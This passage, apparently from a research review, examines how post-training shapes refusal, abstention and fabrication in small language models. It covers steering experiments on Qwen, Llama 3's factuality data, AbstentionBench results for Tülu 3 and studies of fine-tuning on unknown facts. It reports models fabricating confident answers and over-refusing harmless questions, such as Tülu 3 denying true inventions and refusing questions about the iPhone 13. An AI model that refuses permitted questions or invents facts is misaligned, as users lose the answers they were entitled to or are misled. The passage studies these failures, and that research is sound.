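Kazei next tested whether the signal his probe had found affects Qwen's behavior. The probe computes a weighted sum of the model's activations, and the weights define a direction. He added a multiple of this direction to the model's state after the final layer, at the last token of the prompt. He did this only once, before the model began its reply.

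He ran this on 30 questions that Qwen had answered wrongly, 30 that it had refused and 30 that it had answered correctly. The columns give the strength of the push as a multiple of the original state vector's norm (its length). Positive values push toward refusal and negative values push away from it. The table shows the percentage of each group's 30 answers with each outcome.

| Original answer | Outcome | −1.2 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.9 | +1.8 |
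|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Opens with refusal words | 0 | 3 | 10 | 50 | 97 | 100 |
| Wrong | Judged a refusal | 10 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 30 | 30 |
| Refusal | Opens with refusal words | 0 | 23 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refusal | Judged a refusal | 17 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Refusal | Judged wrong | 77 | 53 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct | Opens with refusal words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 63 | 100 |
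| Correct | Judged correct | 93 | 100 | 100 | 87 | 57 | 53 |
| Correct | Judged wrong | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 30 | 33 |

At a strength of 0.9, 30% of wrong answers became refusals, but that is only 9 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 49%. The same push left only 57% of correct answers correct, and more of the rest became wrong than became refusals.

Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers and changed few of the correct ones. Qwen correctly answered at most 2 of the 30 questions it had refused. If it had been refusing questions whose answers it could recall, we would expect more correct answers once it stopped refusing. Its few refusals therefore seem largely justified, even though a recent date triggers them.

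As a control, Kazei repeated the experiment with three random directions and one from a probe trained on shuffled labels. At −0.3, at least 29 of the 30 refusals remained under each control direction, compared with 12 under the real direction. At −1.2, however, one random direction turned 16 refusals into wrong answers. The −0.3 column is therefore better evidence than the −1.2 column, even though the effect at −1.2 is larger.

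### Why the first token matters

At a strength of 0.9, 97% of the wrong answers began with refusal words, but only 30% became refusals, because the push acts only on the first token and the model then continues on its own. Qwen's refusals usually begin with "As", but so do many of its ordinary answers.

One question was who directed the 2024 film *Emilia Pérez*. The correct answer is Jacques Audiard. Without a push, Qwen named Luis Llosa. With a push of 0.9, it still fabricated an answer, Miguel Ángel Martínez, but sounded more careful because it began with "As of 2024".

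Kazei then tested the same 30 wrongly answered questions without the push, making "As" the first token of each reply instead. The judge counted 37% of these replies as refusals. When Kazei made the model begin with "No", 27% were refusals and two answers became correct. These rates are close to the 30% from changing the internal state, which suggests that the push works mainly by choosing the first token. However, 30 questions per test are too few to detect moderate differences.

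He also tried two other directions, one from a sparse autoencoder latent linked to the word "as" and one found by searching directly for a vector that makes refusal openings more likely. The three directions lie 50 to 81 degrees apart, yet each turned about 30% of the wrong answers into refusals at its most effective strength. Different changes to the model's state can evidently produce the same first word, and the reply then continues in much the same way.

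Kazei concludes that the direction controls the opening of a reply and that the rest depends on whether the model has the fact. This fits the correct answers, about half of which survived a forced refusal opening. It fits the wrong answers less well, because the model lacked those facts and still gave an answer about two-thirds of the time. The first token also cannot fully explain ordinary refusals. Qwen refused 30 questions on its own, and all 30 replies began with the same kind of words and ended as refusals.

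Llama also opens some answers with a refusal and ends them with a false claim, even without being pushed. It gave only 12 wrong answers about later events, and all 12 opened with refusal words. Typically, it wrote that it was not aware of something, then continued with "However, I can tell you that" and a false claim.

In Gemma, Kazei applied the push at layer 19 of 26. Pushes of 0.3 and 0.9 times the state's norm turned 30% and 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. A push of about six times the norm raised the figure to 87%, but at that strength the size of the push may matter as much as its direction. Weak pushes meant to remove Gemma's own refusals left at least 26 of 30 in place. The Llama test shows little because it had only 12 wrong answers and the strongest pushes, at about eight times the norm, produced refusals in both directions.

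### Whether answering or refusing is the default

Kazei argues that Qwen3-1.7B answers by default and refuses only when something, such as a recent date, triggers a refusal. Claude 3.5 Haiku instead refuses by default, and he says Gemma 2 does too.

Part of his evidence comes from a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 latents, which Qwen's developers had trained on the base version of the model. The latent for "as" was active before every refusal, but also before 49% of wrong answers. He found no comparable latent for fabrication. The latents most typical of wrong answers responded to topics. One for awards, for example, was active on 22% of wrong answers, 1% of correct ones and no refusals. He interprets this to mean that the model fabricates when it goes through its ordinary process of answering but lacks the fact.

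The search could have missed a relevant signal. The autoencoder captured only about half of the variance in the tuned model's states, and Kazei applied it after the final layer at the end of the prompt, just before the model produces its first word. Ferrando and colleagues found their signal much earlier, on the last token of the name and near the middle of the network. Qwen could have a similar signal there that rarely affects its output. Kazei says his experiments locate where the model commits to a refusal, not what leads to it.

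Qwen's behaviour on ConfabQA's obscure questions also does not show whether it refuses by default, because the questions often contain famous names. A familiar subject, such as a US president or an Academy Award, could switch off a default refusal, as happened when Claude credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write. A model that refuses by default could therefore fail the question about 1909 in the same way Qwen did.

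PopQA is a better test because many of its questions concern little-known people and works. Qwen refused 1.7% of the questions and answered most of them wrongly. If Qwen refused by default but overrode that default this often, the default would have no practical effect, so it is reasonable to describe Qwen as answering by default. By the same standard, Llama comes closer to refusing by default, and Kazei groups it with Gemma and Claude.

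His own results for Gemma do not fit this grouping well, since it hardly ever refused questions in PopQA or TriviaQA. The earlier evidence about Gemma came from changing its internal signals, whereas refusal rates only measure how often it refuses. A model could have a mechanism that suppresses refusals for familiar names and still rarely refuse because its underlying tendency to refuse is weak. A proper comparison would involve looking for signals of familiar names in Qwen and Llama and switching them off, using the same questions for all three models.

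### Llama 3's factuality stage

Kazei's proposed explanation for Llama's refusals is a part of its post-training that Meta calls factuality. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on the family, presents it as a way to make the model "know what it knows" without adding new knowledge. The stage produces training data in six steps:

1. Take a short passage from the pretraining data.
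2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, using the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge how informative each answer is.
6. If the answers are consistently informative and wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal to the question.

The fifth step separates fabrications from answers that are wrong but vague, which keeps the data free of refusals to questions on which the model had not made a specific claim. The sixth step pairs a refusal with the kind of question on which the model tends to fabricate. Meta used the resulting data to encourage the model to answer when it knows the answer and refuse when it is unsure. Meta also added a small set of human-labelled examples on sensitive topics where sources often contradict each other.

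This training could explain why Llama refuses so many PopQA questions. The questions in the factuality data are about things mentioned in the pretraining text, including facts the model did not retain, and the obscure facts in PopQA are of the same kind. To reduce its loss on the factuality data, the model has to distinguish questions it can answer from questions it cannot, and a recent date would help little with that.

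The stage is a weaker explanation for the 97.5% refusal rate on later events, because none of its questions go beyond the pretraining data. Other possible explanations are the dates in the chat template and Meta's training for tool use. That training includes questions about events after the cutoff, paired with calls to tools such as web search. It may have taught Llama to look up recent events, which could lead it to decline when it has no search tool. No published experiment tests this.

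Meta's description of the factuality stage includes no measurement of its effect on refusals. The description is also only indirectly linked to the model Kazei tested. The six steps come from the report on the larger Llama 3 models. NVIDIA's description of Llama 3.2 3B mentions only "a similar recipe" to that of Llama 3.1, with several rounds of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling (in which the model writes several replies and developers keep the best ones for training) and DPO.

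Even if the recipe included the factuality stage, its effect would depend on which model answered the questions in the third step. If the 3-billion-parameter model did, the refusals would match the gaps in its own knowledge. If Meta reused data from a larger model, the refusals would match the larger model's gaps, and the small model would also have trained on correct answers to questions it could not answer. Zhang and colleagues argue that such examples teach a model to guess.

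### Size, family and training recipe

Llama 3.2 3B has nearly twice as many parameters as Qwen3-1.7B, so its size might explain the difference. Kazei addressed this with Qwen3-4B, which is larger than Llama, but he designed that comparison to measure how well a probe can predict, before a model replies, whether its answer will be correct.

He compared each probe with the best classifier that used only the question and details such as its length. On PopQA, the probe beat this classifier by 4.4 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 5.8 for Qwen3-4B and 24.9 for Llama. More than doubling Qwen's size made little difference to this margin, which is good evidence that size does not explain Llama's stronger signal of correctness.

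Llama's signal predicted more than refusals. When Kazei removed the refusals and compared only correct and wrong answers, the margin was still 20.8 points. A probe trained on one of his three question sets and applied to the other two also kept an average of 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. Kazei suggests that training Llama to refuse uncertain questions gave it this signal. Alternatively, Llama may have had the signal after pretraining, and post-training may have connected it to refusals, as seems to have happened in Gemma 2.

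Qwen3-4B, the control, refused 1.6% of the PopQA questions, about the same as the smaller model, so size alone probably doesn't explain why Llama refuses so many of them. But Kazei did not give Qwen3-4B the ConfabQA questions. It remains unknown whether a larger Qwen would refuse more questions about recent events or begin to refuse obscure older ones.

The two Qwen models also share a training method, distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). The small model first trains on replies written by larger Qwen3 models. It then writes its own replies, and training moves its probabilities for each token closer to those of a teacher model with 32 or 235 billion parameters.

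This makes the comparison a clean test of size, since little else changes. It may also explain why Qwen tends to answer. The teacher has probably learned many facts that a model of 1.7 billion parameters has not. When the teacher gives a specific answer, the small model learns to give one too, whether or not it can recall the fact. Nobody has tested this explanation, and a teacher that often refused would pass on refusals in the same way.

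The comparison with Llama involves many differences, including pretraining. Meta made the base version of Llama 3.2 3B by pruning (cutting down) a larger model, then training the pruned model to match the outputs of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. The larger correctness signal and the higher refusal rate could both come from this stage. Kazei acknowledges that his study can't separate the effects of family and recipe, and he proposes changing the recipe within one family.

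Problems with the questions add some uncertainty to the refusal rates. An automated review of the 400 unverified answer keys flagged 22 as wrong or based on a false premise and 43 as ambiguous, and nobody has checked the review. A wrong key does not affect which responses count as refusals, but it can change how many answers count as wrong, and therefore the share of failures that are refusals. The review also found 63 groups of near-duplicate questions, so the 488 questions about later events provide less evidence than 488 distinct questions would. Corrections of this size would not close the gap between 37.4% and 97.5%.

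Kazei is the study's only author, and he relied heavily on AI tools. Google's Gemini wrote the questions and answer keys and was later the second grader, so that check was not fully independent. Anthropic's Claude Code wrote the analysis code and the first draft of the paper. The code, questions and labels are public, so others can repeat the work.

Kazei tested no base models, which is the most important gap in its evidence on instruction tuning. The differences among the three chat models are consistent with post-training setting how often a model refuses, but they do not show how often each model would have refused before post-training. Asking the base versions the same questions, with prompts that allow them to abstain, would measure this.

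## Refusal measured after each stage of post-training

Kazei compared finished chat models, so he could not tell which stage of training produced their refusal behavior. The Tülu 3 models can be compared stage by stage. The research institute Ai2 built them from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and published a version after supervised fine-tuning, another after DPO and a third after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. All versions of a given size share the same pretraining, and Ai2 also released the training data.

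In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested the base model and the three later versions on 20 data sets that mix questions a model should answer with questions it should not. They measured abstention, which is broader than refusal. A reply counts as abstention if it admits ignorance, asks for missing details, corrects a false premise or adds enough caveats to an answer.

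### From base model to final version

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter models and the 70-billion-parameter ones, which are too large to count as small. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Accuracy is the share of correct answers to answerable questions. Both are averages over the data sets.

| Model | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
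|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (Meta's own tuned model) | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the small model's accuracy by 23 points but barely changed its recall. DPO then raised recall by 10 points, and reinforcement learning lowered it by 2.

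The average was flat after the first stage, but results differed by type of question. Recall tended to rise during supervised fine-tuning and DPO on most kinds of question, but it dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning on questions with missing context. Questions with missing context make up 12 of the 30 data sets and subsets in the benchmark, enough to cancel gains elsewhere. Kirichenko and colleagues made some of them by deleting everything before the final question from school mathematics problems. They suggest that Tülu 3's training data contains too few examples with missing context.

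The drop of 2 points after reinforcement learning is small, and the published averages have no error estimates. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding checkable answers makes a model worse at handling questions that have none. They found larger drops in two reasoning models, both far larger than the small models considered here. Recall was 0.43 for s1.1 32B, compared with 0.71 for its starting model, Qwen 2.5 32B. It was 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, compared with 0.66 for its starting model. These reasoning models often expressed uncertainty in their written reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. Zhai, Liang and Kang also warn in *Abstain-R1* that reinforcement learning can encourage guessing on unanswerable questions, at least when abstaining earns no reward.

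The last row of the table shows how much the training recipe can matter. Meta and Ai2 started from the same 8-billion-parameter base model, but Meta's tuned version had a recall of 0.66 and Ai2's final version 0.51. This is stronger evidence that post-training matters than the contrast between Qwen and Llama, which also differ in pretraining. At 70 billion parameters, however, the recall of the two companies' models was within 2 points. Meta's factuality stage could explain some of the gap at 8 billion, although Kirichenko and colleagues did not test this.

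The base model's recall is the least certain figure. Kirichenko and colleagues used a chat template only for the tuned models, so the base and tuned models differed in prompt format as well as weights. Their judge, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, matched human labels on 88% of a sample of replies, but those replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and included none of the rambling text that base models tend to write.

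The judge's prompt also includes a label for whether the model should have abstained. The judge is instructed to treat this label as a noisy reference, but the label could still affect its judgment in unclear cases. The judge would then count rambling replies to unanswerable questions as abstentions too often. If this inflated the base model's recall, supervised fine-tuning may have increased abstention even though the measured average did not change.

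### Why recall is not enough

A model that refuses every question has perfect recall, because it abstains on all the unanswerable ones. But refusing the answerable ones too lowers its precision, the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions. The next table compares two hypothetical models, one that refuses everything and one that abstains on 60% of unanswerable questions and 10% of answerable ones. F1 combines precision and recall as in Khalil and Mourad's competition.

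| | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 questions unanswerable: refuses everything | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 50 of 100 questions unanswerable: selective | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 80 of 100 questions unanswerable: refuses everything | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 80 of 100 questions unanswerable: selective | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

The useless model's recall is 40 points higher than the selective model's. The selective model has a slightly higher F1 when half of the questions are answerable, but not when most are unanswerable. Precision also depends on the proportion of answerable questions. In a data set with none, any model that abstained at least once would have a precision of 1.

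Kirichenko and colleagues focus on recall because precision was close to 1 for most models on most data sets. Tülu 3 is a partial exception because its precision on questions about recent events fell during post-training, meaning that a larger share of its abstentions were on questions it should have answered. In FreshQA, one data set of such questions, a question counts as unanswerable only if its answer changed between late October and mid-December 2024. A model that abstained whenever a question seemed to be about recent events would lose precision on such a test, and Qwen3-1.7B's refusals depend on a similar cue.

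### How little of the benchmark concerns unfamiliar names

Five of the 30 data sets and subsets are categorized as "answer unknown". They include questions about future events and unsolved problems, which nobody can answer, and requests that a text-based assistant cannot carry out. A model can learn to respond that the future is uncertain without learning to detect that a name, such as Storyhouse, was absent from its training data.

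Another four contain false premises, which can be about familiar things. For example, the judge's instructions include a question about whether leopards with wings fly faster than birds.

The closest match is ALCUNA, a set of true-or-false questions about real and fictional species. But the prompt also lists properties of related species, and the model should abstain only if this information is insufficient. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore group ALCUNA with questions that lack context. ALCUNA tests whether a model abstains when the prompt lacks information more than whether it abstains when its own knowledge is lacking.

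No separate figures are available for invented names. Kirichenko and colleagues chart the changes between Tülu 3's stages by type of question. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page, the scores they released do not include a label for each reply, so nobody can use them to separate ALCUNA's fictional species from its real ones. The averages are therefore only weak evidence about unfamiliar names. They make it plausible that DPO increased refusals on such names and that supervised fine-tuning alone did little, but a direct test could show the opposite.

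Some of Tülu 3's gains may also come from training on similar questions. Its training data includes the training split of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and seven of the benchmark's subsets also come from CoCoNot. Kirichenko and colleagues list this overlap as a limitation of their study.

All the Tülu 3 versions are public, so a direct test would take few resources. Researchers could ask each version about the invented names from HalluLens and about familiar and obscure real names, using the same wording for all of them.

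### Offering "Unknown" as an answer

Anyone designing such a test would have to decide whether the prompt tells the model that it may say it doesn't know. HalluLens prompts don't mention this option, while Li and Shi tell models to reply "unknown" if they do not recognise a name. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that this choice can matter a great deal.

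Ling and colleagues gave three commercial models, none of them known to be small, 1,000 logic problems. Each problem listed some facts and a conclusion, and the model had to decide whether the conclusion was true or false. Every problem had a definite answer. When "Unknown" was added as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points on average. Adding the same option to ordinary four-choice questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points.

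Ling and colleagues then returned to the problems on which the models had chosen "Unknown" and made them pick true or false. About 66% of these answers were correct. Guessing would give 50%, so we can estimate the share k of these problems that the models could solve, if they guessed on the rest:

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k = 0.32

By this estimate, about a third of the "Unknown" answers concerned problems that the models could solve. But besides removing the option, the follow-up prompt told the model to pay more attention and said that the problem could be solved by reasoning. Some of the correct answers may be due to this encouragement or to having a second attempt.

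The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the problems whose facts did not settle the conclusion, so they were not choosing it blindly.

Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the rate by at most 6.2 points. Ling and colleagues conclude that adding the option triggers abstention and that its meaning hardly matters. But they still asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined" before listing the three permitted answers, so a simpler explanation may be that models matched the odd word to "undetermined". In one reply, a model described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

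The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of these models. Ling and colleagues used copies hosted by a partner company and report that these copies performed very differently from the public versions.

### Which training makes the option matter

To find out where this response comes from, Ling and colleagues examined three versions of Olmo 3 7B using the logit lens. This method passes the activations at a given layer directly to the model's output step, skipping the remaining layers, to get a probability for each possible next token at that layer.

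They ran each problem twice, once with PROVED and DISPROVED as the permitted answers and once with UNKNOWN added. At each of 33 layers, they measured the log odds of UNKNOWN against the other two words combined. The table shows how much adding the third option raised these log odds, averaged over 800 problems for each version.

| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Mean shift, layers 26 to 33 | Shift at the last layer |
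|---|---|---|
| Base | +4.7 | +5.4 |
| Instruct-SFT (supervised fine-tuning of the base model) | +13.9 | +11.7 |
| RL-Zero-General (reinforcement learning on the base model) | +0.63 | +0.6 |

If these are natural logarithms, a shift of 11.7 multiplies the odds of UNKNOWN by about 120,000. The corresponding factors are about 220 for the base model and 2 for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

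Both prompts contained the same facts and conclusion, so adding the option did not make the problem harder. A signal that depended only on whether the model could solve the problem should have stayed about the same. The much larger shift after supervised fine-tuning suggests that this training made the model more responsive to the answers offered, in addition to any effect on how it handles questions it cannot answer.

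However, the shift does not measure how often a model chooses UNKNOWN. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, so when the prompt permits only PROVED and DISPROVED, a tuned model should give every other word a tiny probability. The odds of UNKNOWN can then rise a lot once the prompt permits it. The longer prompt also contains UNKNOWN three times, which could make the model more likely to copy it.

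The comparison between versions also has weaknesses. The base model received plain text, while the other two received a chat template. RL-Zero-General may tend to write out its reasoning before it gives a label, which would make the probabilities for its first word largely uninformative. Its developers also applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, whereas Tülu 3 had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the small shift in RL-Zero-General does not show how the last stage affected Tülu 3.

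Ling and colleagues also counted how often base and tuned Gemma 4 models chose "Unknown" on solvable problems. In the two smallest, E2B and E4B, tuning raised both accuracy and the number of needless "Unknown" answers. On the harder of the two sets of logic problems, each point gained in accuracy came with a rise of 0.8 to 1.5 points in needless "Unknown" answers. Base and tuned versions of the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters were nearly the same. This is the more direct evidence that tuning affects how often small models choose "Unknown", although the prompts again differed in layout.

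Ling and colleagues propose that the training data causes this. In some examples the model may abstain because the question has no answer, and in others because the question is too hard for it. Both kinds of example end in the same words, so the model may learn to choose "Unknown" whenever it is available and the question looks difficult. They did not test this explanation by changing the data.

None of these problems requires recalling facts about a named entity, and nobody has repeated the experiment with invented names. If the effect also occurs with named entities, offering "unknown" as an answer would increase refusals more in a small tuned model than in its base version, for both familiar and unfamiliar names. A comparison of the two versions would therefore need prompts with and without that option.

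### Refusals triggered by the form of a question

Supervised fine-tuning can also link refusals to features of a question that are unrelated to whether the model knows the answer. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced several such links to Tülu 3's training data. Developers assemble this data from chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, but a chunk can also contain accidental patterns that the model learns.

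About 250 of the roughly 11,000 prompts in CoCoNot ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses in the training data correct the mistake. After training, Tülu 3 also rejected true premises in questions of this form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it replied that he did not invent it.

Murray and colleagues confirmed the cause by training models on different versions of the data. The models rejected fewer true claims when the data contained fewer of the 250 corrections, when it also included correctly answered questions of the same form about real inventions, or when it left out the rest of CoCoNot. Every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so these changes reduced over-refusal without making the models accept many more false claims.

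Recall would be misleading here, because a model that rejected every question beginning "When did" and containing "invent" would do very well on a test with only questions about false inventions. Detecting this rule would require questions about real inventions with the same wording.

A specific name can also trigger refusals. Tülu 3 refused a range of harmless questions about the iPhone 13, which Apple released in 2021, more than two years before Llama 3.1's training data ends. Murray and colleagues searched the fine-tuning data for the phone and found several examples of refusals to give technical details about it. These examples were apparently meant to teach the model to protect confidential information, but it seems to have learned to refuse questions about this phone. Unlike with the inventions, they did not retrain the model without these examples, so the link is likely but unproven.

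A small part of the training data can also cause fabrication. Of Tülu 3's roughly 940,000 training examples, 220 teach the model that Ai2 created it. The model sometimes also claims that Ai2 created other companies' language models, including Claude. A question about who created Claude resembles the questions in those examples, and Tülu 3 gives the same answer.

The format of a test prompt affects whether over-refusal appears. Putting text before the question made Tülu 3 reject fewer true inventions, even when that text consisted of more examples of rejection. A study that puts worked examples in the prompt, as many tests of base models do, could therefore miss over-refusal that users would see when asking the question on its own.

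The later stages do not reliably remove habits learned in supervised fine-tuning. Murray and colleagues followed three other habits through Tülu 3's training, including a tendency to give very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. DPO and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, in no pattern the researchers could predict, but generally did not eliminate them. The researchers did not follow the rejected inventions or the iPhone refusals from stage to stage, so it is unknown whether the 10-point rise in recall after DPO came with more or fewer refusals of this kind.

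## Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

A few training examples about the iPhone 13 probably taught Tülu 3 to refuse harmless questions about that phone. Ordinary training answers may have the opposite effect, and a broader one, because a model that imitates answers containing facts it doesn't know could learn to guess.

### One training pair about an obscure person

Gekhman and colleagues illustrate their data with a question about what kind of work Ron Konopka does, to which the answer is "geneticist". Suppose a small base model has no knowledge of Konopka. In this example, with invented numbers, it assigns half of its probability to text that names no occupation, such as another question or an admission of ignorance, and spreads the other half over many occupations, with 0.1% on "geneticist". The loss on this question-answer pair is −ln(0.001), or about 6.9.

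Training could lower the loss by storing the fact that Konopka was a geneticist, but that helps with only one question. It could also move all the probability to occupations, which doubles the probability of "geneticist" and lowers the loss to −ln(0.002), or about 6.2. The same shift lowers the loss on every other question about someone's work, so thousands of training pairs push the model toward it. After training, the model names an occupation for anyone, including people who do not exist.

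A pair about a person the model knows strengthens recall more than guessing. If the model can already recall that Nicolas Roeg was a film director, it can lower the loss by using that knowledge. The hypothesis therefore predicts that training only on known facts will reduce guessing. It does not predict that the model will start to say "I don't know", because these pairs do not reward refusal.

### Slow learning and rising errors

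Gekhman and colleagues provided the first controlled test, using PaLM 2-M. They graded each question by how the base model answered it before fine-tuning:

| Grade | Base model's answers | Share of questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most probable answer is right with every set of worked examples | 24 |
| Maybe known | The most probable answer is right with some sets | 23 |
| Weakly known | Only randomly sampled answers are ever right | 17 |
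| Unknown | No answer is right | 36 |

They then built training sets of 6,142 questions each, varying the share of unknown questions but keeping the mix of topics constant.

The model learned the unknown answers much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on separate questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known answers but few of the unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the unknown examples made almost no difference. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every training answer, but its accuracy on test questions had fallen from the peak. The fall was larger when the data contained more unknown examples, and it reached 11.7 percentage points when every example was unknown.

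A simple linear formula describes most of the variation in test accuracy (R² = 0.86):

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned, each divided by the size of the training set. If half of the examples are unknown, learning all of them should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the run with that mix, accuracy fell from a peak of 43.0% to 38.8%, also 4.2 points. Accuracy also fell on types of fact that were absent from the training data, although the effect was less than half as large. For example, learning where obscure places are located could make the model worse at naming the founder of a company.

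However, these extra errors concern facts the model already knew. When all the training examples were unknown, accuracy on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the peak to 55.8% after 50 passes. On unknown test questions, no version got more than 3.2% right. The main training sets contained no refusals, so the experiment could not show whether training on unknown facts makes a model fabricate answers when it would otherwise have refused. The model may have learned to guess, or the new facts may have interfered with the stored ones.

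### The default reply to an unfamiliar question

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied the guess itself, using Llama 2 7B. They propose that a model learns one general guess for all the training questions it cannot answer:

P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the training answer to example i, and L is the loss. P does not depend on the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the best P matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would default to this distribution when a new question was unfamiliar.

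They first tested this by fine-tuning two models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. In the first model's training data, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, they were always B or C. Both models usually favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second's approached an even split between B and C.

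For TriviaQA, they compared three ways of labelling the training questions:

| Training answers | Replies to unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | Mostly wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | Mostly "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | A mixture, with "I don't know" no more common than on familiar questions |

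The randomly placed refusals control for the number of refusals, which was the same in both data sets that contained them. That number therefore cannot explain why only one model learned to refuse selectively. For a model to learn this, the refusals have to occur on questions it cannot answer.

The same idea worked in reinforcement learning. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3, so a model with probability p of being right scored 5p − 3 on average by answering. When abstaining scored 0, it was the better choice for any p below 0.6, and the model learned to abstain on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining also scored −3, it was never better than guessing, and the model guessed instead.

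These results show that unfamiliar training questions lead to fabrication if their answers contain specific facts, but can also teach a model to refuse. Because the test questions came from the same collections as the training questions, the experiments do not show how well a default reply learned from varied instruction data transfers to a question about, say, an unfamiliar bookstore.

### Answers written by a larger model

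Developers often train small models on text from larger ones, which have learned more facts. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested whether this makes the small model fabricate more. They had LLaMA 7B and 13B answer the same TriviaQA training questions, kept the correct answers and replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model on either its own answers or the larger model's and tested it on 17,524 other questions. The table gives average results after one to five passes through the data.

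| Replies of the 7B model | Trained on its own answers | Trained on the 13B model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,043 | 7,830 |
| Wrong | 704 | 1,491 |
| "I don't know" | 9,777 | 8,202 |

After fine-tuning on the larger model's answers, the small model was more willing to answer questions, including ones it could get right. It attempted about 1,570 more questions, and correct and wrong answers each increased by about 787, which more than doubled the number of wrong answers.

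Wee and Baghdadi take this as confirmation of the hypothesis, but they also believe that the larger model's data contained fewer "I don't know" answers, because that model got more questions right. That difference alone could make the small model refuse less often, even if it already knew every fact in its training answers. A fairer test would include the same number of refusals in both data sets, as Kang and colleagues did.

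### Rewriting real instruction data

Most instruction data consists of longer answers that mix known and unknown facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of adapting such answers to what a base model knows. They used 3,468 English prompts and human-written replies from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations. Their main model was Qwen3 4B, and they repeated part of the work with Olmo 3 7B.

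The FLAME method has the base model write its own answers to questions that require factual knowledge, because a model's own text should stay within its knowledge. Evidence Rewrite, which Becker and colleagues developed, also starts with the base model's answers but checks each claim against Wikipedia. Another model then writes a new answer from the supported claims.

UNIT_cut and Recall Rewrite start with the human answers instead. UNIT_cut, also an existing method, splits them into single claims and removes those the base model gives a low probability. Recall Rewrite, the other new method, tests recall directly. GPT-5 mini writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions receive a supporting answer and at most two receive a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the human answer without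 the unknown claims, which were 8,199 of 39,853, about a fifth.

Recall Rewrite removes true claims from training answers if the base model cannot recall them. One human answer correctly put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. Qwen3 4B answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined, so Recall Rewrite removed the claim.

After fine-tuning, each model described 500 varied real-world entities (WildHalu) and wrote biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. A judge model split the replies into claims and checked each claim against web searches or Wikipedia, leaving out those it could not confirm or refute from that evidence.

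| Training answers for Qwen3 4B | WildHalu: supported claims (%) | WildHalu: refusals | Biographies: supported claims (%) | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human answers | 76.6 | 2 | 36.0 | 4 |
| FLAME | 73.0 | 6 | 34.0 | 6 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1 | 1 | 42.3 | 6 |
| UNIT_cut | 81.2 | 0 | 45.1 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2 | 55 | 56.2 | 252 |
| Alibaba's full post-training | 85.9 | 85 | 60.5 | 243 |

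FLAME did not help, probably because training on the base model's own answers, which contain fabrications, reinforces fabrication. UNIT_cut and Evidence Rewrite reduced the share of false claims, but the models still attempted nearly every biography.

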